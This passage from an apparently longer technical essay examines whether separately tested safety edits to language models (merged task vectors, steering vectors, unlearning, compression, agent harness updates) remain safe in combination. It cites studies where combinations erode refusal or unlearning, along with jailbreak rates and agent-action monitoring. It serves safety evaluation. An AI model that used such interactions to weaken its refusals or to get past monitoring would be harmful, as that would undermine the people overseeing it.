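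| Model and measure | Unedited | Linear prediction | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 53.50 | 54.70 | 57.78 |
| Llama, safety on harmful requests | 91.16 | 91.10 | 91.72 |
| Llama, avoiding needless refusal | 26.97 | 38.12 | 41.48 |
| Mistral, honesty | 62.17 | 59.35 | 60.60 |
| Mistral, safety on harmful requests | 78.07 | 80.56 | 81.51 |
| Mistral, avoiding needless refusal | 74.68 | 74.86 | 72.90 |

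These predictions are all within 3.4 points of the results, whereas the worst prediction for Gemma was off by almost 37. The smaller errors don't show that the effects add linearly, since many of the separate effects were only a few points. On honesty, the averaged Llama model scored higher than all five models that went into it, the best of which scored 56.00. Averaging can therefore produce a better model than linearity predicts, although some of this gain could be noise.

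Yang and colleagues also propose a merging method that reduces overlap between the main directions of the weight changes and gives less weight to changes that look like noise. In Llama, it raised their combined harmlessness score from 59.07 to 79.60. This score averages two tests, and all of the gain came from the test for avoiding needless refusal, where the score rose from 26.97 to 69.27. The score on harmful requests fell slightly, from 91.16 to 89.92.

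They conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. In Mistral, harmlessness training lowered honesty from 62.17 to 59.00. Honesty training raised safety on harmful requests from 78.07 to 83.98 but lowered its score for avoiding needless refusals from 74.68 to 60.82. These are side effects of each type of training alone, so they don't show how the two interact when combined.

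Merging an aligned model with its own base model is a different operation because it only scales down the change that alignment made. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested nine such mixtures for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Safety on a toxicity benchmark fell as the share of base weights rose, then levelled off near the base model's score, so the drop was not proportional to that share. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

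The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model. Its measurements are reassuring, but they don't establish the general claim, because in a non-linear network a model halfway between two others can behave worse than both. A developer still has to test the merged model.

### Unlearning, knowledge editing and compression

Adding fixed task vectors gives the same weights in any order, since θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ = θ₀ + τ₂ + τ₁. Order starts to matter when a method calculates its change from the model it receives. Suppose two edits each take one gradient step with learning rate η, and let gᵢ and Hᵢ be the gradient and Hessian of edit i's loss at the starting weights. To second order, the final weights for the two orders differ by

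(edit 1 first) − (edit 2 first) ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

The first edit changes the gradient that the second one follows, and the two changes need not match.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, measured order effects in 417 combinations of edits, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Each edit replaced facts, removed hazardous knowledge, or compressed the model to reduce its memory or computation needs. They applied each pair of edits in both orders and defined order sensitivity as the absolute difference between the two resulting scores.

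The experiments used three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely and often ruins the model's other knowledge. Gradient difference also makes the unwanted text less likely, but adds training meant to preserve predictions on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. To replace facts, the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT, a specialised editing method.

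The next table gives the results for the two better unlearning methods, calculated from the reported errors and order sensitivities. Each cell shows the score in the better order, then the worse one. Successful unlearning brings accuracy on hazardous questions down to about 25%, the rate for random guessing among four answers.

| Unlearning method | Method for replacing facts | Success in replacing facts | Accuracy on hazardous questions |
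|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Fine-tuning | 99% / 32% | 29% / 29% |
| Gradient difference | MEMIT | 93% / 53% | 26% / 28% |
| Gradient difference | LoRA | 100% / 44% | 30% / 54% |
| RMU | Fine-tuning | 100% / 99% | 28% / 32% |
| RMU | MEMIT | 97% / 96% | 29% / 30% |
| RMU | LoRA | 100% / 100% | 29% / 29% |

RMU combined well with every method for replacing facts, in either order. With gradient difference, the order could determine whether the new facts survived and, with LoRA, whether the hazardous knowledge was removed. The order that best preserves the new facts may not be the one that best removes hazardous knowledge. Developers also can't assume that an order is safe because the reverse order worked well.

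Low sensitivity to the order of edits doesn't show that their effects add. Two edits could damage each other equally in both orders, which would give a large interaction term and an order sensitivity of zero. The high success rates for RMU rule out serious damage to the two intended effects, but side effects could still interact.

Compression often weakened unlearning. Removing a large share of a model's weights before applying RMU made the unlearning less effective. With GPTQ, which stores each weight with fewer bits, RMU's result differed by 18 percentage points depending on whether compression or unlearning came first. Kolbeinsson and colleagues generally recommend unlearning before compression, although the compression method AWQ worked about equally well in either order with all three unlearning methods.

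When compression removed weights, it was usually better to compress before replacing facts, but with GPTQ it was better to replace the facts first. The pairwise results therefore suggest unlearning first, then removing weights, then replacing facts, but a developer would have to test all three steps together in that order.

A general knowledge test can miss these problems. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with Wanda, a method that removes weights, accuracy on the broad multiple-choice benchmark MMLU differed by no more than a percentage point, whichever was applied first. But MEMIT's success rate in replacing facts was 95% in one order and 71% in the other.

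## What tests of single edits can show about a combination

A developer who has tested several edits separately might argue that they are safe to use together:

1. Each edit passed its safety test alone.
2. The effects of the edits add.
3. The tests covered the inputs that matter.
4. Therefore, the model with all the edits is safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request as long as a margin, such as the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying, is above zero. The margin starts at 3, and two edits each lower it by 2. With either edit alone, the margin is 1 and the model refuses. If the effects add exactly, with no interaction, then applying both edits gives a margin of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model complies.

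### Margins instead of passes

A pass shows only that the margin stayed above zero. Had the developer recorded the margins themselves, additivity would have predicted the failure. If m₀ is the unedited model's margin on a prompt and Δᵢ is the change from edit i, additive effects leave the combined model refusing when

m₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … > 0.

A developer could therefore hold each edit to a stricter limit. With a starting margin of 3, two edits are safe together if each lowers the margin by less than 1.5, and ten are safe together if each lowers it by less than 0.3. The limit has to hold on every prompt, because an edit that leaves the average margin unchanged can still lower it on some prompts.

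Additivity isn't necessary for safety either. With an interaction term I, two edits leave a margin of m₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + I. If I is +2 in the example, the margin is 1 and the model still refuses. This could happen if both edits weaken refusal in the same way, leaving the second little to weaken. Interactions can also help a repair, as they did when Bhardwaj and colleagues added a safety vector to fine-tuned models.

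The developer therefore needs to show only that I is never negative enough to use up the margin left after the separate effects, not that I is zero.

### What a passed test proves

A passing result for a single edit is less reliable than it seems. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety can change with the benchmark and the evaluator. Fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety prompts, and automated judges were unreliable on such answers. This matters for combinations because strong edits often damage coherence. A model that answers a dangerous request with nonsense might pass the test without having learned to refuse.

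A pass also applies only to the settings tested. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a released model's safety can change when its inference mode changes, even if its weights do not, so the study compares Qwen 3 with its "thinking" mode on and off. It also warns against comparing absolute rates of unsafe answers from different evaluators. If a developer adds two edits' effects that were scored by different evaluators, the numbers may be on different scales.

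Developers who combine other people's edits may not know which tests those edits passed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. About a quarter had no safety-specific fields. Safety sections, where they existed, often contained a general warning but no description of how anyone had tested the model or how it had failed. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to record which models a new one came from, how its developers aligned it and how they evaluated its safety.

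### When both edits affect the same prompt

To predict whether a model with several edits will refuse harmful requests, a developer needs to know how each edit affects refusal, so testing an honesty edit only on questions about honesty is not enough. The developer has to test every edit on every edit's test set. With ten edits and one test set for each, that means 100 results, plus the unedited model's scores.

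Weight disentanglement would make these extra tests unnecessary, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define it only for tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and safety edits often act on the same prompts. For example, if someone asks how much of a common painkiller would be fatal, an honesty edit may push the model towards a full and accurate answer, while a refusal edit pushes it towards withholding one. An honesty edit is also supposed to work on every prompt, so its inputs overlap with those of any other edit.

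The definition gives an absurd result when applied to prompts that belong to both tasks. On such a prompt, the combined model would have to give the same output as the model with only the honesty edit and the same output as the model with only the refusal edit. Each edit would then have the same effect F, and their joint effect would also be F, whereas adding the two effects would give 2F. If the developer drops the requirement that the tasks occupy separate regions, only the assumption that the effects add is left, and the developer would have to test it.

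### Rare interactions

Two edits can interact strongly on a few prompts even when their average interaction is close to zero. Suppose the interaction is −5 logits on one prompt in 1,000 and +0.005 on all the others. The average is almost exactly zero, but if the rare prompt is a dangerous request that the model refuses by a margin of 3 logits, the model would comply with both edits applied, even if neither edit had any effect alone.

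A test on 200 randomly chosen prompts would miss every such case 82% of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one. If the model handled a million similar requests a day, about 1,000 of them would trigger the interaction. People looking for ways around the safeguards could find these prompts much faster than random testing.

Averages can also hide differences between combinations. In the study of prompt constraints by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored on average 1.3 percentage points better under three combined constraints than additivity predicted, but two of the eight combinations scored more than 2 points worse. A 2-point difference is only about three of the 164 programming problems, so it could be noise. The spread was wider in GPT-4o, where scores ranged from 0.6 points better than predicted to 8.5 points worse.

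The disentanglement error is also an average over inputs, so it can be low even when there are serious failures on a small share of prompts. For safety, the lowest margins in the test set are more informative than the mean.

### Safe parts that fail together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested how often parts that pass separately fail in combination. They updated the software around an AI agent, such as its memory, prompts and tools, and left the weights of the underlying model, Qwen 3 32B, unchanged. These edits differ from steering vectors and task vectors, but the question is still whether edits that pass separately will also pass together.

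For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither, with each alone and with both. They kept only the pairs where the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and useful. For triples, they also required every pair in the triple to be safe. None of the updates was designed to cause harm.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Eligible triples | Unsafe together |
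|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The rates vary so much between benchmarks that no single figure is typical for steering vectors or task vectors. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the variation to the mix of tasks and to how they chose the pairs.

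Their example is an agent that lets authorised people use the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the authorised group, and another adds an account to the list. Bob can use the new account only if both updates are made. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents. If a forbidden goal requires two capabilities and each of two agents has a different one, neither can reach the goal alone, but together they can. The proof uses a deliberately minimal example, which rules out a general guarantee based on testing the parts separately but doesn't show how often such failures occur.

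Pass-or-fail results can't show whether a combination failed because of an interaction. If a margin starts at 5 and three updates each lower it by 2, it is 3 with one update, 1 with two and −1 with all three. Each update passes alone and in pairs, but the three together fail, even though their effects are additive. The failures that Zhang and colleagues found still refute the assumption that a combination will pass if every smaller combination of its updates does.

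### How many combinations there are

Ten edits form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. If each edit can also run at half strength, there are 59,049 possible settings, including the unedited model. Each new edit adds more combinations to test. For an agent with three types of component and ten versions of each, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 1,300 combinations of versions from different types. One more version of any component adds 120.

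These numbers matter most to someone who offers a library of edits for others to mix. A developer who plans to release one model with all ten edits needs to know about only one of the 1,013 combinations.

Testing only single edits and pairs is enough under certain assumptions. For any set of edits, the margin on a prompt is exactly

m = m₀ + (single effects) + (pair interactions) + R,

where R is the sum of all interactions among three or more edits. Singles and pairs are enough if R is zero, or at least never negative enough to use up the margin left by the other terms. This has to hold on every prompt that matters, at the strengths the developer will use. With all ten edits, R has 968 terms. If each could be as low as −0.01, they could together lower the margin by almost 10.

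Such a worst case may be unlikely, and we have some reason to expect R to be small when the edits are small. Interactions among three edits first appear in the third-order terms of a Taylor expansion, so halving every edit cuts them to about an eighth, while pair interactions fall to about a quarter. But this argument doesn't apply to large edits, and Erramilli measured a clear three-way interaction in GPT-2 small.

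### Keeping edits small

Small edits are the easiest case for relying on additivity, because the interaction between two edits shrinks faster than their separate effects. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer something stronger than an approximation. Their method finds a range for every weight such that the model meets a chosen specification wherever the weights lie within those ranges. It works as follows:

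1. Start with a narrow range around each current weight.
2. Pass these ranges through the network to get upper and lower bounds on its outputs. This costs at most four times as much as running the model normally.
3. Widen the ranges as far as possible while the worst case within the bounds still meets the specification.
4. After any later fine-tuning, move each weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

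The guarantee doesn't depend on how someone trained the update or on whether effects add. Two updates can each stay within the ranges while their sum falls outside them, but the developer can check for this by comparing the summed weights with their limits, without running the model. To protect several behaviours, the developer keeps the weights within the ranges for every behaviour.

The main obstacle is depth, because the bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks, and the early layers of a deep network may become effectively frozen. The experiments used small image classifiers, the last layer of a larger one, and single layers that classify hate speech or sentiment from a language model's fixed representation of a text. Certifying that a chat model will refuse dangerous requests is much harder. The specification also averages over a distribution of inputs, so a model could meet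 it and still fail on rare prompts.

Even without a certificate, keeping an edit small may make it too weak to work, as Shih and colleagues found with steering vectors.

### Making edits separable

Developers can also try to build edits that don't interfere. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue for fine-tuning models in linearised form. Effects on the outputs then add exactly, so developers can calculate the combined margin on any tested prompt from the separate results. They still have to do this calculation, because effects that add exactly can push the margin below zero, as in the example where it falls from 3 to −1.

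*NeST* (2026) confines safety training to selected neurons. Across ten models that developers had fine-tuned for other purposes, the average success rate of jailbreaks rose from 44.5% to 53.8% after fine-tuning. NeST reuses the groups of safety neurons found in the original model and briefly retrains them in each fine-tuned one. This takes less compute than repeating the safety training, but it produces a different edit in every model, so a test of one version doesn't cover the others. Two edits that change separate neurons can also still interact, because later layers can multiply their outputs.

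Steering vectors have a similar problem. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the strength may need retuning whenever someone adds another vector. The original tests of single vectors did not cover the retuned strengths.

Engineers of safety-critical systems deal with interference by stating what each component needs from the others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends explicit contracts, in which each component guarantees some property under stated assumptions. For a refusal edit, a contract might guarantee a margin of at least 1 as long as the activations entering layer 15 stay within a certain region. A developer could then check whether an earlier edit pushes the activations out of that region. Such contracts would be a better basis for combining edits than a list of passed tests, but the paper presents combining such evidence as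 an open research problem. It is also difficult to find a region of activations that reliably corresponds to safe behaviour.

### Testing the combined model

The most direct solution is to test the whole combination as a new model. For prompts, Jadhav and colleagues likewise advise engineers to assess the complete configuration they will use in production. This approach doesn't assume additivity, and a single release requires testing only one combination instead of 1,013.

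Regulators ask for something similar in certain cases. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires a developer to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its earlier case that the risks are acceptable. The developer may reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers plan modifications in advance, with a method for validating them and an assessment of their impact.

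These rules allow a faulty inference. If ten tests each show that a single edit is harmless, a developer who believes that effects add may conclude that the combined change is immaterial, or that the old results still apply. The developer would then never test the combined edits, which could show that the conclusion is wrong.

Other EU rules depend on computing power. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further development by the original provider always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The compute threshold is meant to limit the burden of regulation, not to measure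 changes in behaviour. Summing existing task vectors takes almost no compute, so the modification would fall far below the threshold even if the merged model had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

Whole-model testing also has technical drawbacks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that complete revalidation is often impractical because it takes too much computing or time, or because the original data isn't available. Whole-model testing also reveals only the interactions that the test cases happen to trigger, a limit that Zhang and colleagues note for agents.

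Tests of single edits can help a developer choose prompts for the combined test, though they can't replace it. The developer can add the edits' separate effects on each prompt and focus on prompts where the predicted margin is low or where several edits have large effects. The combined test should also include a random sample of prompts, because some interactions occur on prompts where neither edit has an effect alone.

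Zhang and colleagues supplement testing with monitoring. Their system records which updates might interact and checks any action involving one of those combinations before the agent carries it out. The system reduced the rate of combined failures to at most 1.27% on the three benchmarks while checking only 20% to 34% of proposed actions. This monitoring suits agents because their actions and tool calls are easy to intercept. Two steering vectors, by contrast, are active on every token, so their interaction has no obvious starting point.

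### Training for every goal together

A developer can train for all the goals at once instead of combining separate edits. Training then measures the joint behaviour directly and can correct one goal's side effects on another. MAT-STEER does this with steering vectors.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues object that joint fine-tuning is expensive and limits who can edit models. It needs data for every goal at once, so it cannot be used when different organisations hold the data or when a new safety problem appears after release. Adding or removing a goal means training again, whereas a developer can subtract a task vector in seconds. Joint training also usually minimises an average loss, which can stay low while the model fails on a few prompts where the goals conflict. Training jointly means the developer does not have to infer the combined behaviour from separate tests, but they still have to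 test the trained model on the inputs that matter.
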